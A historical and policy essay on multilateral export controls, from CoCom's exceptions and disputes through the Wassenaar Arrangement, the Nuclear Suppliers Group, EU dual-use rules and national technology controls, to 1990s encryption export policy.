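The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, but they were still a small part of trade. Raanan puts those approved between 1971 and 1975 at $590 million, less than 1 per cent of members' exports to the controlled countries. In the 1980s the United States still submitted most of the requests, but by then many were for sales to China.

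### Britain and the China list, 1957

During the Korean War, CoCom's members placed tighter restrictions on China and North Korea than on the Soviet Union, and set up a separate committee to administer them. This "China differential" became hard to defend after the fighting ended in 1953. A British company could sell some goods to the Soviet Union but not to China, even though the Soviet Union was China's ally and could pass them on.

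In 1957 Britain announced that it would apply the same controls to China as to the Soviet Union, without the agreement of the United States, which wanted to keep stricter controls on China. According to GAO, the other members accepted this because they believed they had no alternative. They could use their veto to keep the stricter list formally in force, but they could not make British officials refuse licences. The United States kept its own embargo on China, so American companies stayed out of the market.

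The Battle Act of 1951 gave Washington a means of pressure by allowing it to end aid to countries that sold embargoed goods to communist states, but Washington never cut off any country's aid under the law. The threat also weakened as Europe recovered. In 1949 American aid to Western Europe was about $6.3 billion, more than three times the region's trade with Eastern Europe. By 1955 that trade was worth $2.5 billion and aid had fallen to $2 billion.

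The wider controls survived Britain's decision. The Soviet list stayed in force and now applied to China too. In 1979 West German officials warned that CoCom might disintegrate if members treated China differently again, this time more leniently. At the end of 1985 the members did so, letting each government approve many sales to China in 27 categories of equipment on its own. CoCom survived, presumably because all the members had agreed to the change.

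### No exceptions after Afghanistan

After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States persuaded its partners to stop granting exceptions for sales of embargoed goods to the Soviet Union. The policy was still in force in 1987. It did not cover Eastern Europe, even though West German officials had pointed out that technology sold there could reach the Soviet Union.

The unanimity rule made the new policy easy to maintain because any one member could block a request. But the allies could have claimed national-interest exceptions if they had found the policy intolerable, so their cooperation suggests that they accepted at least some of the American case. The goods were also on a list that the allies had helped to write.

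The United States met resistance when it made a broader proposal to stop Western companies from building complete factories in the Soviet Union under contracts worth more than $100 million. The ban would have punished the Soviet Union for the invasion but had little to do with any particular military technology. The National Academies panel thought that proposals of this kind could make America's partners less willing to keep controlling the goods that mattered most, even when the United States consulted them first.

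### The gas pipeline, 1981 to 1982

In 1978, the Soviet Union proposed a large pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. European companies stood to win contracts for equipment, and their governments wanted the gas. After the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan stopped American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. The United States also tried to add such equipment to CoCom's list, but its allies resisted.

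On 18 June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that made the equipment under American licences. European manufacturers had to choose between obeying American law and carrying out contracts that their own governments supported. The governments rejected the American claim to authority over companies on their territory, and the companies kept supplying the pipeline.

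Reagan withdrew the order on 13 November 1982, less than five months after extending it. In return the allies agreed to a thorough review of trade with the Soviet bloc. He had imposed the ban outside CoCom's procedures because the allies would not have approved it. The dispute still affected CoCom by making European governments more hostile to American re-export controls on goods that everyone agreed were sensitive.

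The United States had tried something similar twenty years earlier. In November 1962 it wanted to stop its allies from selling wide steel pipe for the Friendship oil pipeline, which ran from the Soviet Union to Eastern Europe. It took the proposal to NATO because it knew Britain would not agree in CoCom. West Germany, over which the Americans had most influence, made its companies cancel contracts they had already signed. Britain ignored the ban, and companies in Italy and Japan sold similar pipe. The Soviet Union finished the pipeline about a year late and expanded its own pipe production.

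### Toshiba and Kongsberg

Between 1980 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines for making ship propellers. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian arms company, supplied the computer equipment that controlled the machines. A more precisely shaped propeller makes less noise, so the sales could help Soviet submarines avoid detection.

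Japan and Norway both had export laws based on CoCom's lists, and neither government had decided to break the embargo. Toshiba Machine told Japanese officials that it was exporting a simpler machine, so the other members had nothing to vote on. The affair became public in 1987, after the Soviet Union had been using the machines for several years.

The Japanese government barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, and the chairman and president of its parent company resigned. In 1988 the US Congress passed retroactive sanctions that barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company from selling to the United States for three years, and barred their parent companies from US government contracts for the same period. The law also provided for similar sanctions in later cases.

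These measures were extraterritorial, like Reagan's pipeline order, but the companies had broken their own countries' rules. Japan and Norway strengthened their export controls as a result. Raanan also describes how the United States fined a Spanish company, Piher Semiconductores, $1 million for re-exporting $2.4 million of electronic equipment to Cuba and the Soviet Union.

The Toshiba case showed that although CoCom's members had the right to stop a sale, they depended on an honest application and on diligent officials in the exporting country. Some governments assigned few staff to this work. Members also sold controlled goods to countries outside CoCom and checked unevenly where the goods went next, which the National Academies panel considered the weakest part of the system.

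### Did commercial rivalry ruin CoCom?

Many European officials believed that the United States used CoCom to protect its own companies. One case involved the West German company Kraftwerk Union, which planned to build a $600 million nuclear power station in the Soviet city of Kaliningrad. In January 1975, while West Germany was also negotiating its nuclear sale to Brazil, Britain and the United States objected that the Soviet Union had not accepted international inspections. West Germany dropped the plan in March 1976, officially because of a disagreement over electricity for West Berlin. Europeans noticed that Westinghouse, an American competitor of Kraftwerk Union, was reportedly interested in the contract. But Westinghouse would have gained little from a ban, since the same objection would have applied to an American reactor.

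French officials complained more generally that a member would object to another country's sale until its own companies could make the same product, and then change its mind. Their example was not entirely convincing, because American controls had given business to a French competitor. In July 1978 President Carter stopped the American company Sperry-Univac from selling a computer to the Soviet news agency TASS. A French company eventually won the contract, although Carter reversed his decision in April 1979.

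The National Academies panel looked for evidence, especially on visits to Europe and Asia, that the United States used the exceptions process for unfair commercial advantage, and found none. The panel was itself American, and foreign companies could not see why Washington had delayed their requests. But GAO's findings support the panel's conclusion, since the number of departments that had to agree was an obvious explanation for many of the delays.

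Rivalry between companies could also help enforcement. West German and French officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that companies watched one another for sales that broke the rules. A company that had lost an order because of CoCom had a strong reason to report a competitor that ignored the rules. Prior approval also removed the advantage of selling first, as long as governments requested approval.

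The 1987 report's main concern was a different commercial problem, the cost of American controls on trade between Western countries. William Finan, an economic consultant, estimated for the panel that export controls had cost the US economy about $9.3 billion in 1985, which he equated to 188,000 lost jobs. Including effects on other businesses raised the cost to $17.1 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*.

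Finan added up the direct costs to American companies, mostly from lost export sales. The larger figure is that total multiplied by about 1.8, on the assumption that a company that loses a sale also spends less on suppliers and workers. Both steps are questionable. The Congressional Research Service (2000) later pointed out that the economic cost of export controls is the lost gain from trade, which is usually only a fraction of the lost sales because the workers and materials can often produce something else. The Research Service's own estimates for later years ranged from $500 million to $14 billion.

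The panel itself said in *Assessing U.S. National Security Export Controls*, another chapter of the report, that both the costs and the effectiveness of the controls were uncertain. The government did not have reliable figures for how much trade they affected. Finan's total is best taken as a rough estimate of the business companies lost. There was better evidence that foreign buyers were turning to other suppliers. European companies repeatedly told the panel that they were doing so, and GAO had found in 1979 that delays over re-export licences led companies to replace American parts.

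The Defense Department rejected the report. Stephen Bryen, a senior department official, argued that weaker controls would give the Soviet Union direct access to American technology and undo an effective programme, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Curbs Backed* (1987). However, the panel wanted stronger common controls on exports to the East and fewer restrictions on trade among countries that applied them, and it had not proposed abandoning CoCom.

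Michael Mastanduno's *Economic Containment*, a political science study of CoCom from 1949 to 1990, gives American leadership a central role in explaining when allies complied. In his account, cooperation was strongest when the controls covered goods of clear military value and Washington held itself to the rules it wanted others to follow. It weakened when the United States tried to use the controls to damage the Soviet economy in general or to punish Soviet behaviour.

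This fits with the allies accepting the policy of no exceptions but defying the pipeline ban. It also helps explain why the many American exception requests did so much harm to CoCom's reputation in the 1970s. The members agreed to a much broader embargo in the early 1950s, but that was during the Korean War, when they feared a wider war and still needed American aid. CoCom lasted for decades after that aid ended, so the aid cannot explain why it survived so long.

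Rivalry slowed decisions, damaged trust and encouraged evasion, but it did not destroy CoCom. In 1979, officials in West Germany, France and Japan often harshly criticized how the committee worked but generally considered it useful. The first ministerial meeting in 25 years, held in January 1982, began a series of reforms while the pipeline dispute was developing. By 1985, the members had settled a ten-year argument over computers and added semiconductor manufacturing equipment, robotics and software to the list.

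### Did the controls delay the Soviet Union?

American officials told GAO in the late 1970s that the United States was several years ahead of the Soviet Union in a number of militarily important technologies. GAO concluded that how much export controls contributed to this lead was unknown and perhaps impossible to measure. Central planning also held back Soviet industry, and there was no way to observe how that industry would have developed if it could have bought freely from the West.

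Individual cases give some idea of the controls' effect. The Soviet purchase of the Toshiba machines suggests that Soviet factories could not easily produce equivalents, and that the controls had made good machines harder to obtain. The 1962 pipe embargo, however, caused a delay of only about a year and encouraged the Soviet Union to make its own pipe.

The results could differ even within one industry. A 1976 study for a US government commission found that the Soviet armed forces often made up for a lack of large computers by using more labour, more time and different military methods. Importing large machines would apparently have added little to their capabilities. Small specialised computers and military software would have let them do things they otherwise could not. If this was right, a narrow embargo on specialised equipment would have achieved most of the military benefit at much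 less cost.

Supporters of strict controls pointed to the cost of leaks. The Heritage Foundation's *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest* cites a 1985 Pentagon estimate that Soviet acquisition of Western technology cost Western defence budgets $20 billion to $50 billion a year. The higher figure would easily exceed Finan's estimate of lost business. But the Pentagon's estimate covers damage from technology that escaped the controls, so it does not measure how much technology they stopped. It also came from the department arguing for stricter rules.

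The National Academies panel called CoCom "reasonably effective, albeit imperfect", and this seems fair. The controls probably delayed some Soviet weapons and made others more expensive, particularly when few countries could supply the equipment.

### Why CoCom ended

The communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989. Western governments soon wanted to help the new governments modernise, but their own export controls had become an obstacle. On 1 May 1990 the United States proposed changes to CoCom and its lists. A delegation from the National Academies was visiting European officials at the time to discuss export controls. In June the members cut the dual-use list to 78 items.

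Some officials and scholars thought CoCom could take on a different task. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 drew attention to the Western technology in Iraqi weapons, and Raanan suggested using CoCom's experience to keep dangerous technology from aggressive governments elsewhere. But CoCom's members had accepted vetoes on their exports because they broadly agreed about the Soviet threat. They disagreed about countries like Iran, which some members considered dangerous while others wanted to sell to it.

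The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. Western governments wanted Russia to help control the spread of weapons technology, but they could hardly ask it to join a committee that still restricted sales to it. They dissolved CoCom on 31 March 1994, before agreeing on its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, which gives members no veto over one another's sales.

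## The Wassenaar Arrangement and the Nuclear Suppliers Group: notice of refusals

CoCom's members gave up their vetoes over one another's sales in January 1994, three months before they dissolved the committee. Each government then decided for itself what to export, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls*. The Clinton administration hoped to replace CoCom by the end of March with a group that included its former targets, but the talks took more than two years longer. The Wassenaar Arrangement's own history records that governments agreed on an outline in December 1995, failed to settle the details in April 1996, and reached final agreement that July, with Russia among the 33 founding members. Until the new arrangement was ready, the former CoCom members kept using CoCom's lists as national controls.

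The new arrangement kept a common list of controlled goods, which members can change only by consensus, but left licensing to each government. The Arms Control Association counts 42 members in the arrangement, which it describes as voluntary and not aimed at any particular region or group of states. Some governments had reservations even about the list. According to a footnote, Russia and Ukraine regard it as a reference to help them select dual-use goods with military uses. Until 2009, the same footnote also named France.

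### What Wassenaar members report

Wassenaar's Dual-Use List contains a Sensitive List, and part of that is a Very Sensitive List. Members report to one another on exports to countries outside the arrangement. How much they report, and how soon, depends on the list:

| | Other items on the Dual-Use List | Sensitive and Very Sensitive items |
|---|---|---|
| **Licence refused** | Totals, twice a year | Each refusal, preferably within 30 days and at the latest within 60 |
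| **Licence approved** | No report | Totals, twice a year |
| **Approval of an essentially identical sale that another member refused in the past three years** | No separate report | Each approval, to all members, preferably within 30 days and at the latest within 60 |

For Very Sensitive items members also promise "extreme vigilance", which each of them defines for itself.

When a member refuses to license an ordinary item, it reports the destination country, the type of goods, the number of licences refused, the quantity and the reason. For a sensitive item, it also names the buyer, any agents and the end user, with their addresses and the stated use, so that an official in another member country can recognise the same buyer in a new application. Reports of approved sales give only the goods, the quantity and the country, and do not identify the buyer.

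Each government decides for itself which refusals are relevant to the arrangement's purposes and reports only those. The duty covers only exports to non-members, so a government does not have to report refusing a sale to Russia, which is a member. Members can ask for more information about a particular sale through diplomatic channels, but the founding document does not say that they will get an answer.

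### The Nuclear Suppliers Group's duty to consult

The Nuclear Suppliers Group grew out of talks that began in London in 1975, a year after India exploded a nuclear device using technology it had imported for peaceful purposes. Seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, took part at first. The United States had wanted West Germany to wait for these talks before selling nuclear technology to Brazil. An enlarged group published guidelines in 1978 and then did not meet again until 1991.

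*Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) attributes the gap in suppliers' meetings mainly to France. Several suppliers wanted to sell only to countries that accepted international inspection of all their nuclear facilities. France would not agree, and its officials said they did not want a CoCom for nuclear technology. The other suppliers chose to stop meeting, although they could have continued to work on other matters, such as dual-use goods and information exchange. Britain knew by 1976 that Pakistan was buying dual-use equipment that was not subject to export controls, but without regular meetings, suppliers took several years to coordinate controls on particular items.

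The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme brought the suppliers back together. A letter in the British Foreign Office files, summarised in NonproArchive's *Pages 43-44 from FCO 177-695* (2023), reports that a working group of 27 nations agreed on draft rules for dual-use goods in only four meetings. The draft included a procedure for notifying refusals and let governments keep unwanted countries out. The suppliers adopted their dual-use rules in Warsaw in 1992.

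Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules, members notify one another when they refuse to allow a transfer of dual-use equipment or technology. They also agree not to approve such a transfer without first consulting the government that issued the notice, according to the group's account of itself in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). BXA, then the US Commerce Department's export licensing office, called this a "no undercut" policy. It expected other members to honour a refusal and to use the consultation procedure if they disagreed.

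An objecting government still has no veto. The guidelines are not legally binding, and each of the group's 48 members makes its own licensing decisions under its own law. The public text, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023), contains only a general call for members to consult "as necessary and appropriate". Under the guidelines, a government considering a sale should also take into account whether the end user has been refused before.

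Nuclear suppliers could probably accept a stronger duty because they agreed more closely about which buyers were dangerous. The group says almost all its members' refusals have concerned countries with nuclear programmes outside international inspection. Wassenaar covers conventional weapons and a much wider range of industrial goods, and its members can reasonably disagree about whether a country is acquiring too many arms.

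### One machine tool under both sets of rules

Machine tools can make car parts, and the most accurate ones can also make parts for nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's list defines them in detail. For example, the machine and the measuring equipment must have been at the same temperature for 12 hours before anyone measures the machine's accuracy.

Suppose three countries, Avonia, Belmark and Corvia, all make such machines and belong to both groups. A company in Dorland, which belongs to neither, orders one from an Avonian manufacturer. On 1 March, Avonia refuses an export licence because it suspects the buyer supplies a weapons programme. The buyer then turns to a manufacturer in Belmark, which applies for a licence there.

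If the machine is on Wassenaar's Sensitive List, Avonia should notify the other members by 31 March and must do so by 30 April. Suppose it notifies them on 31 March, and Belmark's officials read the notice, decide that Avonia is too suspicious, and approve the sale on 20 April without contacting anyone. The machine leaves on 10 May. Belmark has until 19 June, 40 days after the machine leaves, to report its approval. Avonia and Corvia can then complain or relax their own policies, but they can't get the machine back.

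Belmark could also undercut Avonia by accident. If Avonia took the full 60 days to report its refusal, the notice would arrive ten days after Belmark had approved the sale.

If the machine is only on the ordinary Dual-Use List, Avonia includes the refusal in its next half-yearly totals, without naming the buyer. Belmark probably cannot connect the figure with the application it is considering. It does not have to report its approval, so Avonia and Corvia may never learn of the sale.

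Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules, Belmark has to consult Avonia before approving the sale. Avonia can explain its suspicions or suggest conditions, such as a less accurate machine or visits to the factory. Avonia might also learn that Belmark knows the buyer better. If Belmark still intends to go ahead, Avonia's ministers can take the matter up before the machine leaves. If Belmark follows the rule, the delay before detection in the undercutting game described earlier falls to zero. If Belmark also refuses and the buyer then approaches Corvia, Corvia has to consult both governments.

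The same machine can be on both groups' lists, in which case Belmark must consult Avonia beforehand and report to all Wassenaar members afterwards. But both duties depend on an earlier refusal. If the buyer had gone to Belmark first, Belmark could have licensed the machine without consulting anyone. Even for a sensitive item, the other Wassenaar members would only have seen it later in Belmark's half-yearly totals.

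### The European Union's rules

The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation makes a similar duty to consult legally binding. Before granting a licence, a member state must check whether another has refused an essentially identical transaction and, if so, consult that state. After consulting, it may still approve the sale, but it must inform the other member states and explain its decision. The EU particularly needs this rule because most dual-use goods move freely within it, so a company could otherwise look for the most lenient government.

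The regulation also covers notice of new restrictions. A member state can cite public security or human rights to control goods that are not on the common EU list. The European Commission publishes these national lists, which gives other member states a legal basis for requiring their own exporters to get licences for the same goods. Publication comes too late for the other governments to influence the original decision.

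The common list depends on the international groups. The Commission updates it, and the European Parliament and the Council have two months to object, which either can extend by two more. But amendments must reflect commitments that the member states have accepted under a treaty or under Wassenaar, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime or the Australia Group, which deals with chemical and biological items. If one of these groups cannot agree on a new control, the EU may have no basis for adding it.

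### Deadlock after 2022

Russia stayed in Wassenaar after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and any member can block a change to the control lists. A January 2024 European Commission white paper cited reports that Russia had blocked controls on emerging technologies there, according to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). Wassenaar's discussions are confidential, so outsiders have to rely on such accounts.

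Russia had an obvious reason to object to new controls, because they would usually extend the EU sanctions against it. Those sanctions prohibit the sale of dual-use goods to Russia, and define those goods by reference to the common EU list. Any item that Wassenaar added would normally end up on that list, and EU companies could then no longer sell it to Russia.

The groups could still agree on some changes. The EU list that took effect on 20 November 2026 included 2025 decisions by Wassenaar, the Australia Group and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential*. But many of these changes loosened controls. The licensing threshold rose from 1 to 2 kilowatts for certain industrial lasers and from 350 to 500 watt-hours per kilogram for rechargeable battery cells. The clearest example of tightening came from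 the Australia Group, to which Russia does not belong. It extended controls on machines that build DNA to cover those that can make chains of more than 500 bases, down from 1,500.

### Matching controls without a common list

Governments that wanted controls on newer technologies began to adopt them nationally, copying one another. On 6 September 2024, BIS, the successor to BXA, published American controls on quantum computers, advanced chip-making equipment, technology for a new type of transistor used in high-performance chips, and 3D printers for metal parts. BIS acknowledged that the relevant international group did not yet control these items but said several partners already had similar rules. The controls took effect immediately and covered some deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States.

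The American rule gave other countries an incentive to adopt similar controls. Many of the new entries require a licence for exports to every country, including close allies. Export Compliance Daily (2024) explains that a new exemption, Implemented Export Controls, removes this requirement for countries with "equivalent national controls" on the same items. Companies in a country that adopts the American controls therefore get easier access to American technology. Morgan Lewis' *US Expands Controls on Quantum, Semiconductor Tech to Secure Industry Leadership* (2024) quotes a US official who said that an important purpose of the rules was to coordinate controls with "like-minded partners".

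Eligibility depends on the item, so a country can qualify for quantum computers without qualifying for 3D printers. BIS keeps a table of eligible countries and added Denmark, Finland and Japan to it on 17 September 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Updates Eligiblity Table for New Advanced Tech License Exception* (2024).

The EU's own rules require new controls to reflect international commitments. To get round this, the Commission proposed that the member states confirm commitments on items still awaiting agreement in Wassenaar, which it could then add to the EU list. They did this on 23 May 2025, and that year's update to the list created a separate series of EU-only entries, including quantum computers and very powerful chips. The member states accepted a second set of commitments on 15 April 2026. The Brussels Times describes the second set as commitments within Wassenaar,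 while National Law Review places it outside the arrangement's consensus decisions. Both can be right, because the member states were adding to their obligations under the arrangement without waiting for Russia to accept the same ones.

The second set shows how precise matching rules have to be. The EU already controlled chips with a "total processing performance" (a measure of peak computing power) of at least 6,000. It now also controls data-centre chips with a performance between 1,600 and 6,000 if that figure divided by the relevant chip area in square millimetres is at least 5.92. For example, a data-centre chip with a performance of 2,400 needs a licence if its area is 400 square millimetres, which gives a ratio of 6, but not if its area is 500 square millimetres, which gives 4.8.

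By late 2026, at least 29 countries had adopted controls on some of these technologies ahead of Wassenaar: the United States, Japan and the 27 EU members. Other partners also had their own rules. The figure does not count the countries that qualify for the American exemption, which varies by item.

Controls that match when governments adopt them can later diverge. In 2026 the EU kept its control on quantum computers but narrowed a general technology entry so that it no longer covers the technology to develop, produce or use those computers. The EU still controls technology for several key components. If the United States keeps a broader rule, an engineer could need a licence to share a document from Boston but not from Munich. A change to the Wassenaar list would at least have given both governments the same text to start from.

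National controls adopted in this way also fall outside Wassenaar's reporting rules, which apply only to items on its own lists. Members may volunteer further information, but Russia is a member and would receive any notice sent to all of them. The United States and its partners are unlikely to want to tell Russia which buyers of quantum equipment they suspect, and why. EU members can at least consult one another under the EU's own regulation. The American exemption depends only on whether a country has equivalent controls, although two countries with identical controls can still disagree about a buyer.

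### What consensus is worth

Critics of consensus mainly complain that it is slow and that one hostile member can block a decision. CoCom also required unanimity, but its members were allies facing a common adversary, whereas Wassenaar gives a vote on controls to a country that the other members are trying to keep technology from.

The European Union still moved slowly with Russia left out. The Commission made its proposal in January 2024, and the member states took 16 months to accept the first commitments. The second set took another seven months to go from acceptance to law. The United States could act much faster because it needed only a national rule.

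One advantage of consensus is legitimacy, which a smaller group cannot easily reproduce. In the 1970s, nuclear suppliers worried about looking like a cartel, and countries outside the group have since complained that it wants to deprive them of nuclear technology. A list that rivals have accepted is easier to defend against this charge than one written by the United States and its allies.

The other advantage is coverage, because a control does little good if a buyer can get the same thing from a country that does not apply it. Russia is one of the world's main exporters of nuclear reactors, so its agreement to common nuclear rules is valuable even if it takes years to get. Russia's agreement matters much less for advanced chips, which the country does not make in significant numbers. China is a more serious alternative supplier, but it has never belonged to Wassenaar, so consensus decisions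 there would not have bound it.

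## Encryption and intrusion software: controls on code, 1991 to 2017

Western governments have tried to control the export of two kinds of code, encryption programs in the 1990s and hacking tools from 2013. Code is harder to stop than a machine tool, which customs officers can hold at a port. A program can leave the country over a telephone line, and once one person abroad has it, others can copy it at no cost.

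### American limits on encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a string of ones and zeros, can read it. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possibilities as a 40-bit key.

In the early 1990s, American companies could generally export encryption only with keys of up to 40 bits. The limit did not apply inside the United States, but many companies sold the weaker version everywhere to avoid making two, according to Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control*. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains that the controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad and to let the government monitor and influence what companies developed. Senior intelligence officials accepted that their agencies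 would eventually be able to read less foreign traffic.

By the end of the decade, even 56-bit keys gave little protection. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. At that rate, an equivalent search would take about three seconds for a 40-bit key and 20 months for a 64-bit key.

In 1991 the American programmer Philip Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for strong email encryption. He said he would share the code only with other Americans, but it quickly spread around the world. US Customs opened an investigation in 1993, and prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without giving a reason.

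In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise called key escrow, under which people could have strong encryption if federal agencies kept copies of the keys, to be released on a court order. A revised version of July 1996, called key recovery, let trusted private companies hold the keys instead. That October, Vice-President Al Gore offered to let software companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to build key recovery into later ones.

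### Seeking allied support for key recovery

Key recovery would not work if foreign companies sold strong encryption without it. In November 1996 the US government therefore sent David Aaron, its ambassador to the OECD, to win over the allies. His instructions, in the U.S. Department of State's *Transcript of a Signal From Washington to the US Embassies* (1996), were to promote "a global key recovery architecture" and to seek agreement that governments needed timely access to encrypted material, including across borders. He was also to keep in mind the US interest in a strong position for its firms in overseas markets.

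Aaron was supposed to say that the United States had no preconceived solution, but Gore had announced the policy in July and October, and the instructions specified a system with key recovery. The allies could comment on how to build the system, but Washington had decided to use key recovery before asking them. According to Reuters's *U.S. Encryption Envoy Seeks Industry Cooperation* (1997), Aaron claimed in January 1997 that the allies supported both lawful access and key recovery.

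The OECD's members were divided. Jarvis and Martin report that France supported the American proposals, while Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland opposed them on civil liberties grounds. Britain was sympathetic at first, but the Labour government elected in May 1997 backed away. The European Commission rejected key escrow that October, mainly for commercial reasons. It feared that people who thought someone was monitoring their transactions would stay off the internet.

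The OECD's *Recommendation concerning Guidelines for Cryptography Policy* (1997), adopted on 27 March, left governments free to require key recovery or reject it. According to a summary by the web standards body W3C, the guidelines said national policies "may allow" lawful access to keys or decrypted text. They also called on governments to coordinate their policies and avoid unjustified obstacles to trade.

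### The Wassenaar deal of December 1998

Aaron had more success in Vienna, where Wassenaar's 33 members agreed new rules on 3 December 1998:

- General encryption products needed a licence if their keys were longer than 56 bits.
- Mass-market products needed one if their keys were longer than 64 bits. This limit would lapse after two years unless all the members renewed it.
- Products for digital signatures and authentication needed no licence.
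- The existing exemption for freely available software stayed in place.

The United States and Germany both claimed victory. Aaron said in USIS's *U.S. Praises Encryption Controls Decision* (1998) that the agreement went "a long way toward leveling the playing field for exporters". Until then the common rules had not covered mass-market software, so American companies faced restrictions that many competitors did not. In a statement translated in Kuner's *German Government Declares Victory over US at Wassenaar* (1998), the German economics ministry stressed that members had relaxed the controls overall, and added that "certain states" had failed to win special treatment for products with key recovery.

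The German account better matched what happened next. Licensing remained a national decision, so a government that disliked the controls could approve nearly every application. The deal also moved encryption off Wassenaar's Sensitive List and, according to the American statement, ended the reporting requirements, so members would know less about one another's decisions.

According to a news report reproduced by FITUG, a German internet association, American companies such as Microsoft and Intel wanted looser controls at home and had not asked for tighter ones abroad. In the IAB's *1998 Statements on Cryptography* (1998), two of the bodies that oversee internet standards deplored the changes.

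### Counting foreign encryption products

The best evidence on foreign supply came six months later in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999). The researchers started with a database that the company Trusted Information Systems had kept from 1993 to December 1997. To expand it, they posted requests for information to newsgroups and mailing lists, checked trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searched the web. The web searches produced most of the new entries.

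| | December 1997 | May 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign encryption products | 656 | 805 |
| Countries making them | 29 | 35 |
| Foreign makers and distributors | 474 | 512 |

At least 167 of the 805 products, about a fifth, used algorithms that the survey's researchers classed as strong, with keys longer than 56 bits. Britain made the most products (139), followed by Germany (104). The researchers also bought or downloaded many foreign products over the years and judged them comparable in average quality to American ones.

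The survey counts products rather than sales, so a free program that few people used counts as much as a market leader. The update took only three weeks, so its totals are probably too low. Some of the growth may also reflect better searching. Mexico's count rose from one product to six, for example, which the survey attributes to the discovery of five products from a single company. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work. These limits cast little doubt on the basic finding that a foreign buyer could easily get strong encryption without an American licence.

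There is less evidence that American companies lost their market because of the controls. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), which Hoffman and colleagues summarise, found that American software still dominated world markets. The strongest counterexample is Brokat, a German company founded in 1994. It sold software that strengthened the 40-bit encryption in exported American browsers, and by 1998 it reportedly had half of Europe's internet banking market. Brokat and other foreign companies used the American limits in their advertising. Cybernetica, in Estonia, told customers that it could export strong encryption to almost any country.

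Estonia was not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, but most foreign encryption products came from member countries. Of the eight foreign countries with the most products, only Israel was outside the arrangement. The others were Britain, Germany, Canada, Australia, Switzerland, Sweden and the Netherlands. American companies were losing sales mainly to companies whose governments had accepted the December 1998 limits.

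### Why the United States reversed its policy

On 16 September 1999 the administration announced that it would let companies export encryption much more freely. The new rule took effect on 14 January 2000. According to BXA's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), the government would review products before their sale and receive simplified reports afterwards. It kept the power to review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, military organisations and countries of concern.

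Commercial pressure was probably the most important cause. Jarvis and Martin interviewed eleven people from government, industry and campaign groups, and most thought industry's fear of losing foreign markets had ended key escrow. Their study covers events only up to 1997, so it explains the 1999 decision only indirectly. But companies still wanted access to foreign markets in 1999, and by then several congressional committees had approved bills to relax the controls, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. One bill, described at a U.S. Senate hearing, would have freed American products for export whenever foreign products offered the same strength, so a count like Hoffman's would have had direct legal consequences.

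Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, told Jarvis and Martin that nobody had examined the industry's claims very closely. He said companies could perhaps have sold escrowed products in Turkey, for example, with the keys held there under Turkish law, but nobody would have trusted the NSA's opinion of the market. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, gave a security reason for relaxing them. If foreigners were going to buy encryption anyway, he preferred that they buy American products, which the government understood, rather than Israeli, Russian or French ones.

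Court rulings raised doubts about whether the controls were legal. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, had sued for the right to publish an encryption program. In 1996 Marilyn Patel, a federal judge in California, ruled that source code, the text that programmers write, was speech protected by the First Amendment. An appeals court agreed two to one in May 1999, and the government was seeking a rehearing when it announced the new policy. Other judges had disagreed with Patel, and most of the people Jarvis and Martin interviewed gave the early rulings little weight. But Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, considered them the main reason key escrow failed.

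The United States lost its diplomatic case for the controls when allies withdrew their support. France had been the main European supporter of key escrow and had some of the strictest domestic encryption rules of any democracy. In January 1999 Prime Minister Lionel Jospin announced that people in France would be free to use keys of up to 128 bits. The announcement did not end French export controls, and nothing indicates that it decided American policy, but it left American officials with little hope of an international key recovery system.

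Published code made some of the controls absurd. By 1994, a textbook by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier that included printed encryption programs had sold more than 1,500 copies overseas. When the engineer Phil Karn asked permission to export the same programs on a diskette, the State Department classified the diskette as a defence article. Officials were not very worried about free software itself, since PGP was hard to use and they expected amateurs to make mistakes that the NSA could exploit. Free software mattered more for its effect on companies, because foreign programmers could study good code and build products with it.

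### An email in place of a licence

The January 2000 rule replaced the licence for open-source encryption, whose source code anyone can read and reuse, with a notice. To publish the code online, an American programmer only had to email the Commerce Department a copy or the web address by the time of publication. The exemption did not apply if the programmer charged a fee or royalty for products made with the code.

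American officials learned from the notice what code existed and where to find it. The programmer did not have to wait for a reply, which the government was not required to give. An objection would have achieved little, because copies of the code could reach dozens of countries within hours. The same is true of an open-weight AI model.

The rule did not require the programmer to notify allied governments, or the Commerce Department to forward the email to them. Those governments had little reason to complain, since Wassenaar already exempted freely available software and their officials could download the code like anyone else. The change in effect brought US rules closer to those its partners already followed.

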